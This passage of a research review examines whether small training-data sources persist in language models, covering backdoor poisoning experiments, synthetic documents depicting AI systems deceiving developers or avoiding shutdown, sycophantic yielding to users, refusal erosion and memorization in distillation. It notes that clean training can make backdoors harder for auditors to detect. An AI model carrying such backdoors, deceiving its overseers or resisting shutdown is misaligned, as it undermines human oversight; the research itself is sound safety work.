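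The main experiment ended with pretraining, so it shows that a few hundred documents can shape a base model, but not that the effect persists in an assistant built from it. Hu and colleagues tested for a planted behaviour after post-training, using a nearly as small share of documents. Their 4-billion-weight model still sometimes showed the behaviour when the documents made up 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens.

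### What post-training removes

Souly and colleagues did test post-training on a smaller scale, using a different backdoor that made Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German. They gave the poisoned model general instruction training and then 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero with or without the instruction training. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples weakened it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

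The German answers and the compliance with harmful requests disappeared in these experiments, and in both cases the training data included examples that taught the opposite response. Nothing in ordinary post-training data teaches a model how to respond to a trigger for gibberish or for a particular command. Post-training seems to remove behaviours that its examples contradict and to leave most others intact.

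That explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it by planting one behaviour and varying only the post-training data. The models' ability may also have affected the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer harmful requests coherently, which would have left less for safety training to remove.

Training that weakens a backdoor can also make it harder to find. Just after poisoning, Pythia-6.9B sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. A short period of clean pretraining largely stopped these false reactions, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An auditor who tried similar phrases would then have been less likely to notice the backdoor.

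### Ordinary prose about AI

Text can also shape behaviour without a trigger or an attacker. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI systems affect how a model acts when it is told that it is an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and mid-trained them on 50 billion more. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in one set of documents and were misaligned in the other, for example deceiving their developers or avoiding being shut down.

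The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. All the models went through the same SFT and preference training. The table compares their choices before and after this training, with a prompt identifying the model as an AI both times.

| Added documents | Stage at which they were added | Tokens added | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training |
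|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Well-behaved AI | Pretraining and mid-training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Last 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misaligned AI | Pretraining and mid-training | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
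| Misaligned AI | Last 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

The documents about well-behaved systems lowered the rate by 35 points in the base model and by 29 points after post-training when they made up about 1% of the data throughout. Half a billion tokens of these documents, or about 0.09% of the total, were enough to have a lasting effect if they came late.

Documents about misaligned systems had a less predictable effect. When they were added late, they still raised the rate of misaligned choices by about 6 points after post-training. When they were added throughout, they raised the rate by 6 points in the base model, but after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained without them. A source's lasting effect can therefore be the opposite of its initial effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that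 behaviour easier for post-training to target, which the next section discusses.

The synthetic documents closely matched the test, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations for each of the 2,671 scenarios behind these figures. But the effect also appeared on 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents, where documents about well-behaved systems lowered the rate after post-training from 38.8% to 9.6%. General fiction with kindly AI characters worked much less well, which suggests that the result depends on documents that discuss such choices directly.

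The post-training data was also a weak test of whether the behaviours would persist, because its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, while the scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training did remove most of the differences between the models on personality questionnaires. Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same.

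The Allen Institute's own 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 made misaligned choices 13.6% of the time under the same prompt without being trained on these synthetic documents, so a low rate alone is not evidence that a model was trained on such documents. The evidence for persistence is the gap between models that Tice and colleagues trained otherwise alike. They trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

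### Knowledge that was never there

Another way to test persistence is to remove a data source and see whether later training makes up for its absence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the documents their filters flagged, and tested them on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing a list of options.

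The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance. The researchers compared this with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic it has already learned. Models with that protection quickly recovered their knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not, because they had no knowledge of the filtered subjects to recover.

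The effect of removing the text therefore lasted through a fair amount of fine-tuning, but the removed text was not a small source. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the next stage, including many harmless ones that shared vocabulary with the target. The models also did not go through instruction tuning, so the experiment tests whether the effect survives further training on text, not whether it survives in an assistant. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

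O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it. A general tendency, such as toxicity, can arise from many kinds of text. They found that models from another project, trained on data without toxic material, did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. Tice and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this distinction. They removed most ordinary discussion of AI (9.3% of pretraining documents), which lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 30.9%. After post-training, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models narrowed from 14 percentage points to 10.

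### Behaviour that post-training creates

A behaviour can be present before post-training and still take its final form during it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how readily models give in to a user who disagrees with them but offers no new evidence. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. In each trial, they wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then added a user's objection and measured how far the model's position moved. As a control, they replaced the objection with a neutral remark.

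The average level of yielding usually appeared before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion initially made a reversal 24 percentage points more likely than the neutral remark did. The difference reached 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when instruction-style data entered the mix. A small K2-Horizon model yielded from its first published checkpoint, while Apertus, an 8-billion-weight model, yielded little until SFT. Post-training changed the average by a median of 11 points, raising it in some lineages and lowering it in others.

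Which questions made a model yield was a different matter. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in a released model from an earlier checkpoint. They first used only the checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its own pattern of yielding, and calculated

I = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it)

where the errors are sums of squares on questions left out of the fitting. A value of 0 means that the earlier pattern adds nothing, and 1 means that it predicts the released model's pattern perfectly. For reactions to an opposing opinion in six released models, the base model scored at most 0.15. The model's own checkpoint after preference training scored between 0.85 and 0.98. A sibling, which started from the same base but had different post-training, scored at most 0.44.

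Models with a common ancestor can therefore yield equally often but on different questions. Heavier post-training seems to change more of this pattern. In a test with a broader set of user remarks, the base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the pattern in five Olmo 3 models that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning.

By contrast, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) concludes that pretraining is the main cause of cognitive biases in models. These biases are systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. The researchers swapped fine-tuning data between pretrained models, repeated the training with different random seeds, and compared the models' scores across many biases. They attributed a small amount of the variation to chance.

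The two results are compatible, because a model might inherit broad tendencies from pretraining while post-training determines how they appear in particular cases. But neither study removed a small source. The bias experiment compared entire pretrained models, which differ in much more than a few documents, and Huang and Cai observed lineages that other developers had already trained. Their work suggests that sibling models may answer the same question differently even when they have inherited the same general tendency, so inherited behaviour could be easy to miss.

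### Small sources, but rarely early ones

The poisoning experiments used small sources, but not early ones. Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and, in their main experiment, Souly and colleagues scattered their documents across pretraining. If 250 documents are placed at random in a run, the last one comes, on average, 250/251 or 99.6% of the way through. In a run of 260 billion tokens, that leaves about 1 billion tokens of later text.

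In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues varied when the model saw the planted text. They took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining and trained each on this text. All three learned the German backdoor after about four batches, so a model can pick up a backdoor at any of these points. The experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor learned early would last, because the researchers did not continue the earliest checkpoint to the end of pretraining.

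They did follow the latest checkpoint through roughly the last 1,000 steps, after planting the backdoor with five batches, or 0.0035% of the full run. Each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered the backdoor's success rate by about the same amount. In another experiment, they planted the backdoor at the halfway point and continued for at least 1,700 clean steps, which is about 3.6 billion tokens, or little more than 1% of the run. The backdoor again weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been mixed in.

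Early data had a less lasting effect in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. The backdoor worked well when the same planted examples were spread throughout the data.

Two of Tice and colleagues' models provide the closest test of earlier exposure. Both trained on the same half a billion tokens about well-behaved AI during mid-training, but only one had also trained on 5 billion such tokens during pretraining, about 0.9% of its total. Before post-training, the model with the earlier exposure made misaligned choices more often than the other (9.2% against 6.0%). After post-training, it made them less often (12.4% against 20.2%). A second pair, trained on the filtered data, showed the same reversal.

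This comparison holds the later documents constant, so the difference after post-training probably comes from the pretraining exposure, although the order of the other data also changed. But those 5 billion tokens were spread across all of pretraining, up to the start of mid-training. None of these studies confined a small source to the first part of pretraining and then measured behaviour after post-training. The Hubble models from the previous section did confine inserted texts to that early part, but the texts were meant to test memorization, and Wei and colleagues measured recall in the base models.

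## Can early data change how a model learns later, even when tests show no difference?

Early data might also change how a model responds to later training, and the difference would appear only in models others build from it.

### Equal scores, unequal forgetting

Feng and colleagues tested this by training models in three stages. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained each one on a specialized dataset, as its developer would, and then fine-tuned it on a different dataset, as a later user might. In their most controlled experiment, the developer's data came from MusicPile, a collection of music text, and the user's from ChemPile, a collection about chemistry.

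Feng and colleagues mixed a fraction λ of the music dataset into the pretraining data, with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The dataset held 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so even at λ = 1 it made up only about 0.3%, 1.5% or 3% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens. A quarter of the smallest dataset made up about 0.075%.

Each model then trained on the music data until its loss on held-out music stopped falling. Models with and without early exposure reached almost the same loss. But after a further 200 million tokens of chemistry, the more music a model had seen in pretraining, the better it still predicted music.

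The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, which might explain the result by itself. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once. They put a fraction λ of it into pretraining and left the rest for post-training. With 300 million tokens and λ = 0.25, for example, 75 million went into pretraining and 225 million into post-training. Moving data into pretraining left less for post-training, the stage devoted entirely to music, so the loss on music straight after post-training was higher. But the loss on music after the chemistry training was lower.

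Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which is right for a developer who cares about both losses. They also report that retention improved consistently as λ rose, so a developer who cares only about the later model might want most of the data in pretraining.

They then varied the learning rate and other settings in four combinations of datasets. In all four, early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old material and learning the new. In models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 20 billion tokens, early exposure helped when the post-training data was music or Tulu 3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers. With FLAN, an older collection of instruction tasks, it made no noticeable difference to that trade-off.

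During post-training, a developer can also try to prevent later forgetting. Replay mixes a little general web text back into the training data, and dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step. In the small models, adding either method to early exposure worked better than early exposure alone. In the larger models, dropout still helped, but replay alone did little.

These experiments follow the data's influence through two further stages of training, which few studies do. But "early" here only means before post-training. Feng and colleagues mixed the music data throughout pretraining, so the model could have seen some of it shortly before post-training began.

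### A linear model of the effect

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analysed a network simple enough to solve with algebra. It multiplies its input by two matrices, one after the other. Each of the three training stages asks for a different overall matrix, but all of these matrices share the same set of directions. The network then has one strength to learn for each direction, and Feng and colleagues call these its features. They assume three kinds:

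- **Invariant features**, for which every stage wants the same strength.
- **Inconsistent features**, which every stage uses, but for which post-training wants a greater strength than pretraining or the user's fine-tuning.
- **Specialized features**, which only the post-training data activate. In the other two stages, the input in these directions is always zero.

Because there are two layers, the strength of a feature is a product, a × b. Suppose the data call for a strength of β and the input in that direction has variance v. The loss is v(ab − β)², and one step of training at learning rate η changes a by

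change in a = −2ηv(ab − β)b

The same formula with a and b exchanged gives the change in b. Neither a nor b changes if both are zero or if v is zero. In the first case, the feature can never start to grow, however much it would help fit the data. In the second, it keeps its current strength.

Without early exposure, pretraining leaves the specialized features at practically zero. Post-training cannot strengthen them from there, so it reduces error by strengthening the inconsistent features instead. The user's fine-tuning then weakens the inconsistent features, so the model forgets what it learned in post-training.

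Early exposure changes the starting point for post-training. If the post-training data make up a share α of pretraining, each specialized feature has an effective strength of αβ during pretraining. When αβ is large enough, the network learns the feature, and post-training can then raise its strength to β. Fine-tuning on the user's data does not change the feature, because those data never activate it. A small α can be enough if β is large.

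The formal proof has a gap. It assumes that post-training wants the inconsistent features at a strength p of more than 2β. It also assumes that mixing makes the specialized features more prominent than the inconsistent ones, so that the network learns them first:

αβ > αp + (1 − α)q

where q is the strength that pretraining wants for the inconsistent features, and is never negative. But this second condition implies that β is greater than p, so the two assumptions cannot both hold. The two situations in which nothing changes do not depend on them. The conclusion about forgetting does, because if the mixed network learns the inconsistent features as well, fine-tuning will weaken them there too. The linear model is therefore a plausible picture of the mechanism, and the case for the effect rests on the experiments.

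Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a larger public model, OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned its SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its own SFT data. Its predictions worsened less on examples that the base model had predicted well. Among examples that the SFT version had predicted equally well, the decline was about a quarter as large for those the base model had predicted well as for those it had predicted less well. This agrees with the smaller experiments but is weaker evidence, because the experiment did not control what the base model had seen, and a model can also predict text well because the text is ordinary.

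### Specialized data from the start of pretraining

A company with a small private dataset usually saves it for fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company should instead repeat that data from the start of pretraining, then fine-tune on it as usual. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% came from a specialized dataset of about 300 million tokens. A 5% mixture repeats such a dataset about 33 times. They fine-tuned every model until its loss on held-out specialized text stopped falling, so too little fine-tuning could not explain any difference between the models.

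The table shows the gain from early mixing over fine-tuning alone. The last column compares the 1-billion-weight model with an unmixed 3-billion-weight model. A value of 100% would mean that early mixing made up for the whole difference in size.

| Specialized data | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
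| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

Even small reductions in loss can matter, because larger models and longer runs also lower the loss only slowly. The advantage of mixing grew with model size up to 3 billion weights, the largest tested, and was greater when the specialized data was less like the rest of the pretraining data. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation with 160-million-weight models, early mixing reduced the loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

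Part of the effect became visible only during fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, the mixed and unmixed models predicted general web text about equally well. During fine-tuning, the mixed models lost less of this ability. They also overfitted less, meaning they learned fewer patterns that held only for the particular training examples. Even the model that had already trained on the music data 33 times overfitted less than a model that had not seen it before fine-tuning.

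One reason may be that the mixed models had less left to learn. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* derives an upper limit on how far fine-tuning can raise the loss on general text:

rise in general loss ≤ conflict + Lη × (starting loss on the new task − lowest possible loss)

The conflict term adds up how far the fine-tuning steps point against the direction that helps with general text. L measures how sharply the general loss curves, and η is the learning rate. A model that starts closer to its target has a smaller second term. This explanation fits the results of Baek and colleagues, whose early and late data came from the same field. It fits less obviously with those of Feng and colleagues, in which early training on music data reduced the damage from later training on chemistry data.

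Replaying general web text during fine-tuning did not fully make up for a lack of early mixing. When Baek and colleagues made this text 10% of the fine-tuning data, the model without early exposure improved but still fell well short of the mixed model fine-tuned without replay. The mixed models also stayed ahead when both kinds of model had 20% replay.

When Baek and colleagues used only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, mixing the data in early helped less as pretraining grew longer and could eventually do harm. For the 30-million-token dataset, pretraining without music for 180 billion tokens and then using a 1% mixture for the last 20 billion worked better than mixing from the start. These results conflict with the paper's advice to add specialized data as early as possible.

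They attribute the problem to excessive repetition, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The late mixture contained 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes over the dataset, and the weakest early mixture, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, contained the same amount. Although this small source was repeated equally often in both, late exposure did better.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* reports a different pattern for large mixtures. In models with 70 and 160 million weights, a mixture of 80% code gave the best results when it began early in a 128-billion-token run, but did worse than a 10% mixture when it began after 105 billion tokens. These shares are far larger than the small sources this report covers.

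*Mix Early, Forget Less*, an ICLR 2026 abstract, also reports less forgetting when relevant data makes up a few percent of pretraining. Its design is so similar to Feng and colleagues' that it may be an earlier version of the same work, so it should not count as a separate confirmation.

### Models that look alike and then diverge

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for models that pass the same tests but respond differently to later training. They took OLMo 2 1B after its first 49 billion tokens of pretraining, made six copies, and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source. They call these 500 million tokens the final window, which equals 1.02% of the tokens before it.

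Two of the six windows contained ordinary web text, selected in different ways. The others contained mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussion of how AI systems should behave, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers, and then criticized or rewrote them.

All six models went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then went through the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a general collection that does not target safety. Models often refuse less after such training, as a side effect. Lu and colleagues measured the loss as refusal erosion:

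erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the next stage

They averaged the refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests, after removing test questions that also appeared in the safety text. For the models whose windows held ordinary web text and safety text, the figures work out as follows:

- web text: 89.5% − 57.3% = 32.2 points lost
- safety text: 88.2% − 64.2% = 24.0 points lost

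The safety-text model's refusal rate started 1.3 points below the comparison model's and finished 6.9 points above it, so its window prevented a relative loss of 8.2 points. Comparing only the final rates would have understated this effect, and comparing only the rates after SFT would have missed it.

After SFT, the two models differed by 1.3 points, just short of statistical significance with only three runs of each. By then, the safety-text model also scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. But neither a developer choosing between them nor an auditor would have found any sign that one would keep its refusals better.

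The protection depended on the window's content. The discussion of AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, but it gave no consistent protection. Mathematics and the second selection of web text didn't either. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, for unclear reasons. A model with no extra window lost 37.8 points, so even ordinary web text had helped slightly.

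Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of later training and with a second model family, Pythia. In the two tests that used reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the paired models learned the task equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety-text model kept its refusals.

| Later training | Model | Points lost, web-text window | Points lost, safety-text window |
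|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, AI-rated answers | OLMo 2 1B | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preference training, human votes | OLMo 2 1B | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | OLMo 2 1B | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | OLMo 2 1B | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference training, AI-rated answers | Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The Pythia models differed more before preference training. After SFT, the model with the safety-text window refused 79.6% of harmful requests, and the other refused 84.3%. After preference training, the model with the safety-text window refused more often, at 69.1% compared with 59.0% for the other.

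The window preserved a general readiness to refuse. The OLMo model with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. Tests of personality and flattery showed no stable effect. Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism. Preference training moved the weights of both models by almost the same distance.

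### The effect of order and of the window's share

To test whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues gave two models the same two 500-million-token windows, one of safety text and one of web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, the models lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three sets of harmful requests, an average of 20.9. With the safety text first, they lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, an average of 35.9.

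The second model had seen all the text that the first had seen, followed by another 500 million tokens of web text, about 1% of its training so far. That was enough to remove any sign of the protection. A similar block from the first weeks of a long pretraining run would therefore probably have no such effect on the finished assistant.

The protection also shrank when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints of the same run, where the window made up a smaller share of the model's training. These figures include the overlapping test questions, so the first differs slightly from the 8.2 points above.

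| Tokens before the window | Window's share | Points of refusal protected |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4.001 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 4.5 points) that it could be zero. The last result is hard to interpret as a measure of erosion, because models built from that checkpoint refused nearly every request in one of the three test sets, both before and after preference training. But comparing their final refusal rates directly also showed no advantage for the safety text.

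A model at 4 trillion tokens differs from one at 49 billion in more than the relative size of its window, so Lu and colleagues also kept the starting point at 49 billion tokens and shortened the window. A window of 50 million tokens, or 0.102% of the 49 billion, still had a clear effect, while the effect of 5 million tokens, or 0.010%, was close to zero. If the effect depends on this share, a single obscure website would supply far too little text in a run as long as DeepSeek-V3-Base's.

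### Why "early" and "last" do not conflict

Feng and colleagues found that earlier exposure helps, but Lu and colleagues found that the safety text has to come last. The experiments arranged the data differently. Feng and colleagues mixed music throughout pretraining and then trained on music again in the next stage, so no long stretch of other text came in between. In the reversed order that Lu and colleagues tested, one block of safety text came first, followed by a block of web text and then SFT.

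Feng and colleagues also measured how well a model still predicts the kind of text it had seen early, whereas Lu and colleagues measured how well it keeps a behaviour that SFT had taught, after a window of related text. A source could help with one and not the other.

The results suggest that repeated exposure up to the start of post-training can make later learning more durable, while exposure that stops earlier can lose its effect. In the Hubble experiments, memorized passages similarly faded once copies of them no longer appeared in training. Baek and colleagues' comparison of music data seen early and late in training also favours recent exposure when the source is small.

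The linear model would predict more persistence than this, because in that model a specialized feature survives any amount of later training that does not activate it. The order experiment is a reason not to assume that later training will leave the feature inactive. Ordinary web text includes crime, conflict and advice, so it probably activates many of the same features as safety text. What a model learns from music notation might last longer, because notation has less in common with web text.

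Feng and colleagues' design could test this with one change to when the models see music. One set would see it only in the first quarter of pretraining and another only in the last quarter, and both would then go through the same post-training and chemistry training. Comparing the first set with models that saw no music in pretraining would show whether early music alone still had an effect.

### When to introduce safety data

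In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was introduced. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some versions, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text judged safe.

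The results are mixed. With ordinary text generation, starting 20% or 60% of the way through training produced the safest base models and the safest models after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. But when Sam and colleagues used SafeBeam, which discards continuations if the model assigns a high probability to the harmful-text tag appearing later, the models that had seen the tag from the beginning were safest in all three tests.

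The experiment cannot show whether early safety data is enough on its own, because every model that received the data continued to receive it until pretraining ended. Models that started earlier also trained longer on the mixture containing safety data, for 600 billion tokens if they started at 0% and 240 billion if they started at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more exposure did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount cannot explain everything. The experiment does test whether early safety data adds anything to later safety data, and the result depends on how the model generates text. Feng and colleagues and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) both omit this dependence when they cite the experiment as evidence that earlier is better.

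*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for starting before post-training. It compares models trained to produce reflections on safety only in post-training with models trained to do so in both pretraining and post-training. Further fine-tuning quickly erased this behavior in the first group but affected it less in the second. The second group had also received more of the relevant training in total, as in the main experiment of Feng and colleagues.

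Tice and colleagues gave two models the same stories about well-behaved AI in mid-training, but only one had also seen such stories in pretraining. The models then responded differently to the same post-training, with the rate of misaligned choices rising by 3.2 points in the model with the earlier exposure and by 14.2 points in the other.

Stories about misaligned AI had a similar delayed effect. Post-training cut misaligned choices by 24 points in the model that saw these stories throughout, compared with under 4 in the model that saw no added stories. The stories may have made misaligned behavior easier for post-training to target. Consistent with this, Sam and colleagues found that the earlier a model began to see safety data, the more easily a simple classifier could separate harmful from safe text using the model's internal activations, especially when the data included tags.

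But the stories carried no such tags, and post-training also cut the rate by 20 and 26 points in the models that saw the bad examples only near the end. Those models had simply started from a much higher rate. The evidence that early bad examples make a model easier to correct is therefore suggestive at best.

The effects of earlier training may not last when later data directly contradicts it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested models from the Gemma and GLM families and found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override the motivation that mid-training had taught. Most of its conditions had only one run, but it covers a case that neither Feng and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested. Their later training taught chemistry, general helpfulness or arithmetic, and was not designed to reverse what the earlier data had taught.

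## Does distillation pass on text the teacher memorized?

The experiments so far followed text through copied weights. A distilled student often starts from different weights, so it can learn about the teacher's training text only through the teacher's outputs. The teacher may reproduce a memorized passage in the text it generates for the student, which then trains on the passage itself. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out this risk, which is greatest when students train directly on a teacher's text.

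A student can also learn a memorized passage from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher assigns an unusually high probability to the token that comes next in the original text. A student trained on soft labels learns to match that probability, even if the teacher never writes the passage out.

### How temperature flattens a memorized spike

In soft-label distillation, a setting called the temperature controls how sharp the probabilities are. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use the standard loss, which at each position in the text is

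loss = T² × Σᵢ Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and Qᵢ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree on every token. Each model first gives every token a raw score z, which the temperature T converts to a probability:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The factor T² keeps the training steps at a similar size when T changes.

Suppose the teacher has memorized a reference number whose next digit is 7, and only three tokens are possible. The teacher's scores are 6 for "7", 2 for "3" and 0 for "1". At temperature 1, the probability of "7" is exp(6) / [exp(6) + exp(2) + exp(0)] = 403.4 / 411.8, or 98%.

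| Temperature | "7" | "3" | "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 39.1% | 32.0% | 28.9% |

A higher temperature flattens the spike but does not remove the memorized information. The loss divides the student's scores by the same T, so a student that matched the bottom row exactly would have the same gaps between its scores as the teacher, and would again give "7" a probability of 98% at temperature 1. But a smaller student usually cannot match the teacher everywhere, and at a higher temperature the loss puts relatively less weight on the spike and more on the alternatives.

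Hard labels can be the opposite extreme. If the teacher always generates its most probable token, the label is "7", just as it would be at a temperature of zero.

### Students that train on the same material

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 12B on a million 256-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. They then trained a student, Pythia 1.4B, to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages at temperature 2. As a baseline, they fine-tuned a second copy of Pythia 1.4B on the passages in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

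The table shows the share of passages memorized in this experiment and in three variations.

| Models (weights of teacher and student) | Data | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12 billion, 1.4 billion) | FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia (12 billion, 1.4 billion) | Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion, 1 billion) | FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
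| Qwen3 (8 billion, 1.7 billion) | FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The Pythia students memorized 2.4 times less than the baseline on FineWeb and 2.1 times less on Wikipedia. They also predicted unseen text slightly better than the baseline did, so they had not simply learned less.

Borkar and colleagues define a passage as inherited if the teacher and the student memorized it but the baseline did not. In the main experiment, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student inherited 18 of them, or 0.9%. Those 18 made up about 2.5% of the passages the student memorized. Inherited passages made up a larger share of the student's memorized passages in the other experiments, at 9% for Pythia on Wikipedia, 13% for OLMo 2 and 27% for Qwen3.

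This definition leaves out any passage that the baseline could also memorize. The teacher and the baseline had also memorized 676 of the student's 706 memorized passages, mostly predictable text that compresses well. The student may have learned some of these from its teacher, but it had also trained on the passages directly, so the experiment cannot show which. If a student never sees the original text, these easy passages might be the most likely to pass from teacher to student.

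Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to raise the probability of the exact next token, even where its predictions are uncertain. Borkar and colleagues found that the baseline did this on many passages that the student did not memorize. The soft-label loss allowed the student's predictions to remain uncertain.

They also trained a student on hard labels, using text the teacher wrote when given the first 50 tokens of every passage. This student memorized as little overall as the soft-label student (0.07%) but inherited 50 of the 1,955 passages instead of 18. For each of those 1,955, the teacher's text included the next 50 tokens of the original word for word, because the teacher had already recited them from the same prompt when it was tested for memorization. The student therefore trained on the recited text but learned to recite only 2.6% of these passages. The baseline had also failed to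 memorize them, so they were hard for a model of that size.

A follow-up experiment tested pretraining text, with Pythia 12B at step 116,000 as the teacher. The text came from the 1,000 steps just before that checkpoint, about 0.9% of the teacher's training so far. A student with 2.8 billion weights trained on this text five times with soft labels and memorized 0.06% of it. The public Pythia model of the same size saw the text once and memorized 0.27%.

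Distillation seems to reduce memorization more when the student is much smaller than the teacher. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on 10,000 instructions with answers and distilled it into smaller versions using the same data. The soft-label student with 120 million weights memorized 10% of the examples, compared with 33% for a model of the same size after ordinary fine-tuning. At 760 million weights, the figures were 47% and 52%. The study was small and used one dataset.

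### Translation students that memorize more

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found the opposite. They trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, in five language directions, and had each model translate all the source sentences in its training data. They then trained a smaller student on these translations, and a baseline the same size as the student on the original translations.

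The teachers reproduced an average of 18.4% of the original translations exactly, so only those translations appeared in the students' training data. Yet the students matched the originals exactly 3.4% more often than the baselines did. They also showed 57% more extractive memorization, which means producing the training translation from at most three-quarters of the source sentence. For example, a model might output "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" when given only the start of the Polish phrase, without the part about football.

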